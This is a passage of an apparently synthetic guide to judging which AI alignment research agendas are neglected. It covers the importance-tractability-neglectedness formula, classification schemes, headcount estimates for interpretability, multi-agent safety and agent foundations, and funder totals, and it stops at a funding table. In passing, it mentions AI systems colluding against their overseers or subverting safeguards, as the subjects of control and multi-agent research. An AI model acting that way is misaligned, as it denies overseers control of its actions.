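# How to judge which AI alignment problems are neglected

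## What it means to call an alignment problem neglected

Calling an alignment problem neglected is a claim about how effort is distributed across the field's open problems. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. The claim matters most to those deciding which of several problems should get more resources, such as a foundation with money for one more grant or a research strategist who can staff one more team. Both want to know where the addition would do the most good, and the number of people already working on each problem is one of the few relevant facts that anyone can count.

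The choice is usually between research agendas, which are bodies of work that share a method or an aim and are often spread over several organisations. For example, interpretability is research into what computations inside an AI model produce its behaviour, multi-agent safety deals with risks that arise when several AI systems interact, and agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. An agenda is usually aimed at some threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Effort on an agenda can be counted in dollars, papers or full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is the equivalent of one person working full time, so two researchers who each give half the week to agent foundations make one FTE.

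### Little effort, little progress, too little effort

People use "neglected" in at least three ways. The first is that little effort goes into the problem, such as when a dozen people work on it or funders spend a million dollars a year. We use this meaning from here on, and it can be checked with some patience. The second is that researchers have made little progress compared with what the world needs, which can be true even of a problem with hundreds of people working on it. The third is that less effort goes into the problem than would be best, so moving a person or a dollar there from somewhere else would do more good, and this is the only one of the three that implies what a funder should do.

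Nuclear fusion shows how the three can conflict. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) put annual spending on fusion research at about $5 billion, which is a lot of effort. Working fusion had still not been achieved, but he guessed that it would be worth $1,000 billion a year and had a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far. On those guesses, each further dollar returns about $22, which suggests that the world may be badly underinvesting. The numbers are rough, but they don't need to be very accurate to show that a field that already receives a lot of money can still be underfunded.

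A problem can also have few researchers and not need more. Hardly anyone researches teleportation, and nobody has made progress on it. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said Bell Labs left such problems alone because nobody had a way to attack them. In alignment, interpretability might have many researchers and deserve more, while agent foundations might have few and already have enough. A neglect score, like those the researcher Andrew Critch gave to a list of AI research areas in 2020, is therefore hard to use until the reader knows whether it means that few people work on an area or that more people should.

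"Less effort than would be best" needs a standard of what is best. Cotton-Barratt derived one for a simplified case in which a single funder pays for all the research on a problem. The funder can spend a dollar on research today or hold it for a year and earn interest at a rate *i*. Spending it today adds a chance of *k/z* that the solution comes a year sooner, where *z* is everything spent on the problem so far and *k* is a constant that reflects how solvable the problem looks. If having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, research today is worth *kB/z* per dollar. This value falls as *z* grows, and the funder should keep spending until it drops to *i*, when total spending reaches *kB/i*. A problem with less total spending than this gets too little effort, even if many people work on it. With 3% interest, and at least an even chance of a solution before total spending has grown a thousandfold,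 *k* is about 1/15, and the right total is roughly twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

Nobody can estimate *B* for agent foundations with much confidence, and a year's delay may lose far more than a year's benefit if developers build dangerous systems in the meantime. A large funder, or a coordinated group of funders, faces a looser version of the same question. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a career advice organisation, suggests that such groups work out the ideal allocation of people across problems and then ask which way the current allocation should move.

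### The three-factor formula

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is the usual tool for evaluating a single grant or hire. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours turned that into a scoring system, with the three factors named "scale", "solvability" and "neglectedness".

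Cotton-Barratt did not set out to formalise the framework, but the expression *kB/z* fits it. *B* is the size of the benefit, *k* is the tractability, and 1/*z* is large when little effort has gone in. The 80,000 Hours version has the same three parts and gives each a unit.

| Factor | What it measures | Unit | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good a full solution would do | good done ÷ % of problem solved | 1,000 units of good in all, so 10 for each 1% solved |
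| Tractability | How much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort | 10% for a doubling, so 0.1% for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | How large an increase one more person makes | % increase in effort ÷ extra person | 50 people at present, so 2% per person |

Multiplied together, they look like this:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

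"% of problem solved" divides in the first bracket and multiplies in the second, so it cancels. "% increase in effort" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. In the invented example the product is 10 × 0.1 × 2, or 2 units of good for one more researcher. Now let 500 people work on the problem and leave everything else alone. One more person is then an increase of 0.2%, and does 0.2 units of good. As Kwa points out, the resource can be anything that adds up, so dollars or researcher-hours fit the last bracket equally well. (The example spreads the gain from a doubling evenly over the whole increase. If early additions achieve more than later ones, the next person does somewhat better than 2 units.)

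The factor of ten between the two cases comes entirely from the neglectedness term. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a popular version of the same advice from 80,000 Hours, explains it by the cost of doubling a problem's funding. If one problem receives $1 billion a year and another $10 billion, and doubling the funding would solve a tenth of either, the same progress costs ten times as much on the second. This reasoning assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this may not hold while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. Many alignment agendas could be that small.

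A low headcount also doesn't guarantee a high product. Suppose 10 people work on one problem and doubling that number would solve 0.1% of it, while 1,000 people work on another and doubling that number would solve 10%. One more person would solve about a hundredth of a percent of either problem, so if the two are equally important, the funder has no reason to prefer the one with fewer people. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of ill health. Only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes, but one reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard.

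The formula can use either total effort so far or current effort. Cotton-Barratt used total spending to date in the single-funder model, and annual spending in a second model where other funders are active. The choice depends on whether the work lasts. Malaria nets wear out after two years, so only recent spending affects what the next net will achieve, whereas a vaccine only has to be invented once, so all past research on it counts. Most alignment research is like vaccine research. If an agenda employed many people for a decade but employs few today, researchers have probably already found its easier results, which a count of current staff wouldn't reflect.

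According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation with actual figures. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, so the scores are added rather than multiplied. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with 10 staff scores 10. The percentage increase is undefined for a problem with no staff, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

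The organisation trusts a comparison only when the totals differ by 4 points or more, which is a factor of a hundred, so the scores allow only coarse comparisons between alignment problems. An agenda with 20 researchers and one with 200 are 2 points apart, which is not enough to choose between them unless importance or tractability also favours the smaller one. A headcount that is wrong by a factor of two changes the score by only 0.6 points, so the count can be fairly rough.

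### The objection that neglectedness is redundant

In ordinary speech, a problem is tractable if a given amount of resources, such as a million dollars or one more researcher, would solve a good part of it. Tractability in this sense is measured in "% of problem solved ÷ extra person", and multiplying it by importance gives the good done per extra person. This estimate already reflects neglectedness, because one reason an extra researcher would get far is that few others have taken the easy results. Adding a separate score for neglectedness therefore counts the same fact twice, a fault that 80,000 Hours acknowledges in the informal version of its own framework.

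MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, set the matter out in symbols. Let *W* be the work done on a problem and *X* the progress made. The value of a little more work is then the value of a little more progress multiplied by d*X*/d*W*, the progress that the extra work brings. They grant that d*X*/d*W* would be the natural thing to call tractability. The formal version splits it in two:

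d*X*/d*W* = (d*X* ÷ %d*W*) × (1/*W*)

Here %d*W* is the increase in work as a proportion of existing work. Tractability now covers only the progress from a *proportional* increase in work, and neglectedness, 1/*W*, converts that into progress per person. In the invented example, the formal definition splits the everyday figure of 0.2% of the problem per researcher into two factors, 0.1 and 2, so nothing is counted twice when they are multiplied.

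A funder who can say directly what a particular team would achieve has no need to estimate neglectedness and tractability separately, since only their product matters. Alignment funders can seldom say that. They can find out roughly how many people work on a problem such as multi-agent safety, which leaves only tractability to guess, and Cotton-Barratt argued that errors in that guess do limited damage. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability *k* equals *p* divided by the natural logarithm of *y/z*, where *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and that of 10,000 is 9.2, so a funder who expects a problem to need 100 times the current spending when it needs 10,000 times is wrong by a factor of a hundred about the work required but by only a factor of two about tractability.

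Kwa similarly thinks that most problems people seriously consider are within a factor of 100 of one another. Both make an exception for problems that may have no solution, and Kwa adds another for problems that nobody has a plan for attacking. Critics could argue that parts of agent foundations fall under these exceptions.

### Leverage in place of neglectedness

The multiplication is true by definition, but a high 1/*W* counts in a problem's favour only if returns diminish. MacAskill and colleagues show how odd the terms become otherwise. Suppose that every researcher contributes the same amount, as when people haul away a heap of rubbish (Kwa's example). Doubling a staff of 100 then clears ten times as much as doubling a staff of 10. By the formal definition, the heap becomes ten times more tractable and ten times less neglected when the staff grows from 10 to 100, although each extra worker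 still clears the same amount.

Their alternative drops neglectedness and uses two other factors. The first is the average progress per unit of work, which is *X*₀, the progress that would count as a full solution, divided by *W*₀, all the work a solution would take. This measures how easy the problem is overall. The second factor, which they call leverage, is the progress made by the next unit of work divided by that average. If a problem would take 1,000 researcher-years, the average year solves 0.1% of it. If the next year would solve 0.3%, leverage is 3. For the rubbish heap, leverage stays at 1 throughout. Under diminishing returns, it falls as people join, so a newly opened problem tends to score high. But a problem can have high leverage even when many people work on it, so leverage is a better guide than a headcount to whether easy progress remains.

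Nobody knows *W*₀, the number of researcher-years it would take to solve a problem such as interpretability, or whether "solve" is the right word for it. Without that total, we can't calculate the average contribution of a researcher-year and compare the next year with it. People still use headcounts largely because they can obtain them.

### The order of an assessment

All three factors have to describe the same problem, so an assessor first defines that problem. The assessor then counts the people, money and papers devoted to it, and decides how much machine-learning research without a safety label to include. Next, the assessor asks researchers what they think the field undervalues and compares the existing work with the threat models. If few people are working on the problem, the assessor looks for the reason, forecasts whether others will take it up anyway, and only then estimates what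 one more researcher or dollar would achieve. Some earlier judgements of neglect are now old enough to check, which helps the assessor decide how far to trust the result.

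## Choosing what to assess: a problem, a method or an agenda

How many people work on a problem depends on how the assessor defines it. Someone who tests whether two AI systems will collude against their human overseers could count towards multi-agent safety, research on deception, or AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from an AI system even if it is trying to subvert its safeguards. The assessor can't tell from the data which classification is right, and if they divide the field finely enough, nearly every topic has only a handful of researchers.

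### Splitting and lumping

Dividing a problem into smaller parts shouldn't change the estimate of how much good one more researcher does, because it doesn't make anyone more productive. In the invented problem from the previous section, one more researcher joining 50 others does 10 × 0.1 × 2, or 2 units of good. If that problem is divided into five equal parts with 10 people each, one more person increases the effort on a part by 10%, compared with 2% for the whole, so each part looks five times as neglected. But solving 1% of a part does only 2 units of good, compared with 10 for 1% of the whole. The product is 2 × 0.1 × 10, which is still 2 units.

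The estimate goes wrong when it combines the headcount for one part of a problem with the importance of the whole problem. The product is then 10 × 0.1 × 10, or 10 units, which is five times too high. This is an easy mistake because people tend to argue for the importance of a broad problem, such as AI systems interacting across the economy, and then point out how few people study one part of it. On 80,000 Hours' scale, dividing a problem into a hundred parts adds 4 points to each part's neglectedness score, which is the minimum gap the organisation requires before it trusts a comparison.

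Assessing a problem as a whole can hide a neglected part. Suppose one part of the same problem accounts for half the value but has only 5 of the 50 researchers. One more person there would do 10 units of good and one more person on the rest about 1.1, but the figure for the whole problem would still be 2. It therefore makes sense to assess parts separately when they differ in importance or staffing and results from one don't help much with the others. If results do help, researchers on neighbouring parts are also contributing, and leaving them out makes the count too low.

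### By problem, by method or by group

Dividing the field by problem, or what could go wrong, suits a funder who wants to reduce a particular risk. It also fits the three-factor formula best, because importance is a property of problems. But one piece of work can bear on several problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field, links agent foundations to three: specifying human values, keeping AI systems open to correction, and stopping their goals from going wrong in new situations. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), can also group every agenda by problem, with 24 under specifying human values and 6 under keeping systems open to correction. Adding up the people under each problem would count many of them more than once. The list of problems also depends on one view of the field, and a researcher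 with a different view would draw up a different list.

Dividing work by method, such as interpretability, is more useful to someone planning a training programme or hiring a team, since people who share a method share skills and can move between projects. But a headcount for interpretability doesn't show how many of those people are trying to detect deception and how many are trying to change a model's behaviour. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), notes that a lot of interpretability work is in practice aimed at interventions for alignment or control, and gives this as one reason for having no overall category called "alignment".

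Groups are the easiest to count because they have names and staff, and they are what funders give money to. But a large group does many things. A 2025 list of 70 technical AI safety organisations puts each one in a single category, so all 40 people it counts at the AI company Anthropic fall under interpretability. Arb Research names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and interpretability is one of them. A list of safety organisations also leaves out people who do relevant work elsewhere, such as in ordinary university departments.

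### What the Shallow Review calls an agenda

The Shallow Review is the most detailed public map of technical AI safety, so many assessments of neglect will start from it. The 2025 edition, the third, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts the work into about 70 research agendas. Coefficient Giving funded it. The reviewers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that it listed three of the company's outputs under titles that don't exist, although the links led to real work.

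Arb Research's unit of analysis, the agenda, mixes the three kinds of division. A shared method or aim can hold an agenda together, but so can "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The resulting agendas are very uneven. Anthropic's work on circuits has a clear programme, whereas post-training teams at most AI companies do "iterative alignment", the adjustment of models by optimising their outputs, without thinking of themselves as part of an agenda. By the 2024 edition's guesses, one agenda had one researcher, Steve Byrnes, and iterative alignment had more than a thousand, so counting agendas gives little idea of how effort is distributed.

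The reviewers arrange the agendas as a tree but let the same person or paper appear on several branches, because researchers and agendas don't match up one to one. This is more accurate than assigning each person to one agenda, but adding up the entries would count some people and papers more than once, and reading one entry alone can mislead. For example, the entry on "tiling agents", which concerns how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals, names only Abram Demski. A funder who read only that entry might think nobody else was working in the area. But Demski also appears under agent foundations with seven other people, and much of their work is closely related.

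The scope matters just as much, because a topic missing from the review may be neglected, out of scope, or not yet written up. The review leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability evaluations, and work close to policy or products, such as standards and automated cybersecurity. It relies on public information, mostly papers and blog posts. The reviewers say they try to include early and hard-to-describe work but mostly fail, and the 2024 edition excluded anything without a manifesto. Arb Research itself warns that omitting a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about its relevance.

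### Why two editions are hard to compare

The 2024 edition had six top-level groups: understanding existing models, controlling them, safety by design, getting AI to solve the problem, theory, and miscellaneous. In 2025, the reviewers replaced the split between understanding and control with one between "black-box" work, which studies a model's behaviour from the outside, and "white-box" work, which looks inside it. Evaluations, previously part of understanding, and multi-agent work, previously part of theory, each became a top-level group. The reviewers also moved from agendas built around prominent people towards ones built around types of solution.

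Each of these changes can look like growth or decline. In 2024, the review listed activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals, under the heading of control. In 2025, it listed "activation engineering" under white-box safety, which the reviewers equate with interpretability. Anyone who compared the two headings would conclude that interpretability had gained researchers, even if nobody had changed jobs. Multi-agent safety changed in a similar way. In 2024, the theory section included a research programme on how agents combine into larger agents under "understanding agency", and listed Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo among the names. In 2025, both names appear in the new multi-agent section. The review also grew from about 300 links to about 800, which the reviewers attribute both to the field's growth and to having searched harder.

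A fixed rule for sorting papers would make the years easier to compare. The reviewers tried automatic clustering, asking an AI model to rebuild the taxonomy from the papers up, but dropped the result because it wasn't very good. They split and merged many agendas by hand instead, and *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes the resulting taxonomy as specific to its year. Better clustering wouldn't fully solve the problem, because clusters recomputed each year would also change with the papers. An assessor who wants a trend has to choose one definition and sort the entries from both years by it. Both editions come with a spreadsheet, so this is possible, though tedious.

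### Multi-agent safety under several schemes

The number of agendas counted as multi-agent safety depends on the classification scheme. The 2025 review lists six under the heading "Multi-agent first". Two of them concern interactions between several AI systems. One develops theory, mostly from game theory, and the other builds tools for testing and auditing. The other four are broader. They cover aligning AI with human practices and institutions, with civic principles, and with the values of many different communities, as well as aligning whole markets or cultures. A reader interested in AI systems colluding or destabilising one another might reasonably count only the first two agendas rather than all six.

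Arb Research guesses that the two agendas have 20 to 25 FTE between them and that all six have 40 to 65. Even the lower total may be too high, because seven of the nine names under tools also appear under theory. Unless each guess includes only part of a person's time, the sum counts some people twice. But the section leaves out relevant work elsewhere in the review. A paper on scheming between language models is under scheming evaluations, and a benchmark of how models collaborate and deceive one another is under red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults.

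The field is smaller in the list of 70 organisations, where only two (Vincent Conitzer's research group and the company Softmax) come under "multi-agent alignment", with 11 FTE between them. The list puts the Alignment of Complex Systems group under "interdisciplinary" and the Meaning Alignment Institute under "value learning", although Arb Research names both in its multi-agent section. Counting them as multi-agent would bring the total to 19 FTE. Arb Research also names the AI Objectives Institute in that section, but the list puts the institute's 16 people in a separate table of non-technical work.

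In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided AI reliability and security research into 105 topics for experts to rate. Six topics, including collusion, security and the stability of networks of agents, are under multi-agent interactions. Three more are under cooperative AI and mechanism design (designing rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes). Arb Research includes accommodating many value systems in its multi-agent section, but *Expert Survey* puts it in a different category, on choosing values for AI.

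| Scheme | Narrow boundary | Broad boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research, by agenda | 2 of about 70 agendas (20–25 FTE) | 6 of about 70 agendas (40–65 FTE) |
| 2025 list, by organisation | 2 of 70 organisations (11 FTE) | 4 of 70 organisations (19 FTE) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, by topic | 6 of 105 topics | 9 of 105 topics |

The estimates of staff run from 11 to 65, and most of the difference comes from what each scheme includes. The number of topics the survey lists for an area doesn't measure effort, since a long list may only mean that someone thought carefully about how to divide it. Interpretability, explainability and transparency together have seven topics, only one more than multi-agent interactions, although far more people work on interpretability.

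Policy documents can scatter multi-agent safety further. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts infrastructure and institutions for AI agents under societal resilience, while a companion report on managing the risks of agents includes multi-agent stability as one of its ten principles. Anyone looking for a single chapter on the subject could easily miss one of them.

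### Setting the boundary before counting

The assessor should write down the boundary, including how to treat borderline cases, before looking at any numbers. A narrow definition of multi-agent safety might be "research on harms that arise from interactions between AI systems", which includes collusion but excludes work on the values of different communities. A broad definition would include both. The order matters because anyone who chooses the boundary afterwards can usually find one that gives the answer they wanted. For example, an organisation applying for a grant can describe its field so narrowly that nobody else works in it.

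The assessor should then report both counts and distrust any verdict of neglect that holds under only one of them. For example, the claim that fewer than 20 people work on multi-agent safety is true of the organisation list but not of Arb Research's six agendas. The claim that fewer people work on multi-agent safety than on interpretability is more reliable. The organisation list has 122 FTE under interpretability, or 82 without Anthropic, against 11 or 19 for multi-agent safety. Interpretability is therefore about 4 to 11 times larger, depending on where the assessor draws the boundaries. On 80,000 Hours' scale, multi-agent safety would score 1.3 to 2.1 points higher on neglectedness.

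## Counting the people

Once an assessor has set the boundary, the most direct measure of effort is the number of people working inside it. The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the source of the list of 70 organisations in the previous section. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety. In September 2025, he put the number at about 600, plus another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

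Readers of the 2025 estimate tried to compare these totals with other fields. One pointed out that the UK alone had 690,900 green jobs in 2023, and another replied that those aren't research jobs. McAleese noted that the Apollo programme took roughly 400,000 people, while one person worked out the law of gravitation. So 600 is small by many standards, but a funder can't tell from the total whether it is too small. The count is more useful for comparing agendas, and its details matter a great deal in those comparisons.

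### How McAleese made the estimate

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at its FTE. At the large AI companies, he tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. He then put each organisation in a single category, such as "interpretability" or "evals". He plotted the totals for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted exponential curves to them, which gave yearly growth of 21% in FTE and 24% in organisations.

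The first version reported 620 active FTE at 68 organisations. It listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. When a reader asked if this was intentional, McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced the two rows with one of 30. The corrected text gives 604 active FTE at 67 organisations, but the foot of the table still shows the old total of 645, which includes teams that have closed. An error of 20 people is minor for the field as a whole, but it is more than the list's total for multi-agent safety and agent foundations combined.

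For the three running examples, the table gives these figures:

- Interpretability has 122 FTE at ten organisations. Anthropic has 40 of them, the start-up Goodfire 29, the non-profit Transluce 15 and David Bau's academic group 12. Six smaller groups share the other 26.
- Multi-agent alignment has 11 FTE, with 8 in Vincent Conitzer's group and 3 at Softmax.
- Agent foundations has 18 FTE on paper, but 10 of those belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical team the table marks as closed in 2024. MIRI now appears in the non-technical table as an advocacy group with 5 staff. That leaves 8 FTE, at Dovetail Research, CORAL and Orthogonal.

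The difference between 11 and 8 is too small to be meaningful. It equals about 0.3 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, and one new grant could reverse it. The difference between either number and 122 is much harder to dismiss, though the 122 figure has problems too.

### One category per organisation

Putting each organisation in one category counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, but it also misses interpretability researchers at other companies. Arb Research lists interpretability teams at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but McAleese put all of DeepMind's 30 people under "misc technical AI safety research" and all of OpenAI's 15 under "LLM safety" (the safety of large language models). With the counts for other organisations unchanged, the interpretability category would have 82 people if nobody at these three companies worked on it and 167 if everybody did. McAleese's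 total of 122 happens to be near the middle of that range.

The miscellaneous category is a bigger problem for anyone assessing a small agenda. It has 190 of the 604 active FTE, nearly a third, and includes training programmes and shared offices whose members work on many topics. Some of them surely work on multi-agent safety or agent foundations. There is no particular reason to expect them to be spread across the other categories in proportion, which would multiply each category by about 1.5 and keep the order the same. Ten more people would more than double agent foundations.

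### People the list leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics work on safety more or less full-time without belonging to such an organisation or describing themselves that way. McAleese agreed, and said that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave the example of someone who calls themselves an LLM researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The list gives that person no weight at all. (Whether it should is a separate question, about research without a safety label.)

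When the forum user Vaipan asked McAleese what had happened to the old figure of 400 people in AI safety and governance, he answered that academia had probably grown faster than new organisations had, so the number "could be much higher" than his model's estimate.

The CHAI researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The technical table lists one group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. The researcher thought the table's figure of 10 for CHAI was far too low and estimated 18. In 2022 McAleese had put the same group at 25, with a range of 5 to 50. Another reader believed that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table.

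Some corrections lower the count. The non-technical table lists 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought that maybe a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks in question. Broad institutes like this one inflate the policy figures, whereas on the technical side most people who knew a group from the inside said its number was too low.

Researchers who work alone barely appear, and Steve Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy are the only individuals with their own rows. But McAleese's 2022 count had an "other" row for independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes, which made up 80 of his 277 technical FTE. Such people are easily counted twice. McAleese first based the row on authors who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, until a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent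 ones were already counted under their employers. He then checked each author and kept only those who didn't work at any organisation on the list.

The missing "other" row probably affects agent foundations more than interpretability, because people can do mathematics or philosophy without a laboratory or a computing budget. If a MIRI researcher carried on independently after the team closed, the list would no longer count them, even though they were still doing the work.

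### How fast the field is growing

McAleese got a growth rate of 21% a year by assuming that each organisation has had its present staff since it opened, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on reducing extreme risks from AI. The model gives about 50, and McAleese accepted that this was too high. Overstating early staff numbers makes growth look slower than it was. In his 2022 estimate, he instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, and got 28% a year.

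The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, and the new count is about 25% higher. Some of the difference comes from better searching. The 2025 table dates the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 people, to 2018 and Sharon Li's group in Wisconsin, with 10, to 2020, but neither was in the 2022 table. Together they make up a quarter of the difference.

Another reader noticed that revisions to past years always seemed to go up. McAleese's first estimate had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his second had more than 100. If each new search finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the reader argued, the true number is probably higher than the latest count too, perhaps by 50 to 100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people rather than 604. McAleese said he had revised the figures because he had included more organisations and changed his assumption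 about how organisations grow. The first reason supports the reader's argument, but the second raises the 2016 figure without identifying anyone new, so the revisions are some evidence of an undercount, but weaker evidence than they look.

The total grew from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 30% a year. Excluding the 2022 list's "other" row, which has no equivalent in the 2025 list, raises the rate to about 45%. An assessor could therefore defend any rate from 21% to 45% for the whole field. For a single small agenda, a fitted rate is close to meaningless, because one team opening or closing can double or halve the total.

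### Counting by agenda

Arb Research avoids the one-category problem by guessing the FTE for each agenda instead of each organisation. Its ranges are wide, with several of the theory agendas at 1 to 10 FTE, which could mean one person or a small institute. The two ends of that range are 2 points apart on 80,000 Hours' scale.

The largest number in the review is for iterative alignment, the routine work of AI companies' post-training teams. Arb Research puts it at more than 500 FTE "in some sense", almost as many people as McAleese counts in his entire technical list, which excludes these teams. Including them would cut interpretability's share of the field from 20% to about 11% without changing the number of people who work on it, so a share of "the field" is a poor measure of neglect.

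| Running example | McAleese, by organisation | Arb Research, by agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 FTE (82 without Anthropic) | 384–934 FTE across 14 agendas |
| Multi-agent safety | 11 FTE | 20–25 FTE across 2 agendas, or 40–65 across 6 |
| Agent foundations | 8 FTE | No figure for the agenda itself; 5–23 FTE across 3 related agendas |

The interpretability range is the sum of the guesses for all 14 agendas in the review's white-box section. The largest is reverse engineering (100 to 200 FTE), which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. The related agendas for agent foundations are tiling agents (1 to 10); the learning-theoretic agenda (3), which aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents; and natural abstractions (1 to 10), which studies whether different minds learn the same concepts.

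As with the multi-agent agendas, these sums count some people twice unless each guess includes only part of a person's time, and the guesses don't seem to do that. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the page for work that applies simple interpretability tools to immediate safety problems, estimates 30 to 60 FTE and names ten people. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who probably both spend little time on this work. The entry for "other interpretability" gives the same range, and its list starts with the same names. If the two entries describe the same group, the total counts 30 to 60 FTE twice.

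An assessor who doesn't know how much the agendas overlap can still put limits on the combined number of people. It can't be lower than the low end for the largest agenda, reverse engineering, which would be the total if everyone in the other agendas also worked on that one. It can't be higher than the sum of all the high ends. For interpretability, the limits are 100 and 934. Even the lower limit is more than the 65 people in multi-agent safety under Arb Research's broadest definition, so the claim that more people work on interpretability doesn't depend on how much the agendas overlap.

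### Safety staff at the large companies

Outsiders find it hardest to count people inside the large AI companies, which employ many of the field's researchers and rarely publish staff lists. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) and wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a news-site summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

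Those figures are second-hand, and Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed. They are compatible with Arb Research's estimate that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at one of them. But they are far higher than McAleese's numbers. He counts 85 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and has no row for xAI. Mentat reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI alone, where McAleese counts 15.

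The two counts probably differ thirteenfold because they cover different jobs, since the six months between them can't explain the gap. Mentat points out that "safety" can include alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety, which is the work of dealing with abusive users and harmful content. A company could have 200 people in all of these and very few working on how to align a system more capable than its developers. We therefore can't learn much about any particular agenda from Olson's tally, and adding it to McAleese's total would count some people twice.

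The percentage is even less useful for this purpose. It may reflect a company's priorities, but the neglectedness term in the three-factor formula depends on the number of people, not their share of the staff. If a company doubles its total staff and increases its number of safety researchers by 50%, their share falls by a quarter even though the problem becomes less neglected.

### Reporting a headcount

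A usable headcount has a range, a rule for who counts and a date. McAleese gave ranges in 2022 but only single figures in 2025. He calculated his overall range for 2022, 99 to 558 technical FTE, by adding up the low estimates for every organisation and then the high ones. This assumes that the guesses are all too high or all too low. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The wider range is probably better, because a single decision about what counts as safety research moves many of the guesses in the same direction.

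The assessor should state whether the count includes academics outside safety organisations, independent researchers, students, support staff and post-training teams, and how it treats someone who works on two agendas. Splitting that person's time between the agendas is best if the data allow it. Otherwise the assessor can report the number of people involved in each agenda without adding the numbers together. The assessor should also state whether the count covers only people, since AI systems now do some of the research.

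These numbers become outdated quickly. At 21 to 30% annual growth, 604 FTE in September 2025 would become about 770 to 840 by December 2026. The increase could be larger, because AI safety research fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Many of them were junior, though, and not all will have found work in the field.

For late 2025, an assessor could report multi-agent safety as 11 to 65 FTE. The low figure covers only the staff of dedicated organisations, and the high one includes work on aligning AI with groups and institutions. Agent foundations would be about 8 to 30, with the three related agendas included at the high end, and interpretability about 80 to 930. Interpretability clearly has the most people, since its range lies entirely above the other two. Most of the range for agent foundations lies inside the range for multi-agent safety, so a funder shouldn't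 choose between those two on headcount.

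## Counting the money

For a funder, spending is a more natural measure of effort than headcount, and it includes things that headcount misses, such as computing power. But most public figures are totals for a whole funder, so finding the amount spent on one agenda takes a lot of sorting.

### What the funders give

The fullest public totals come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders from an online grants platform. Its figures, last updated on 1 November 2026, add up as follows:

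| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
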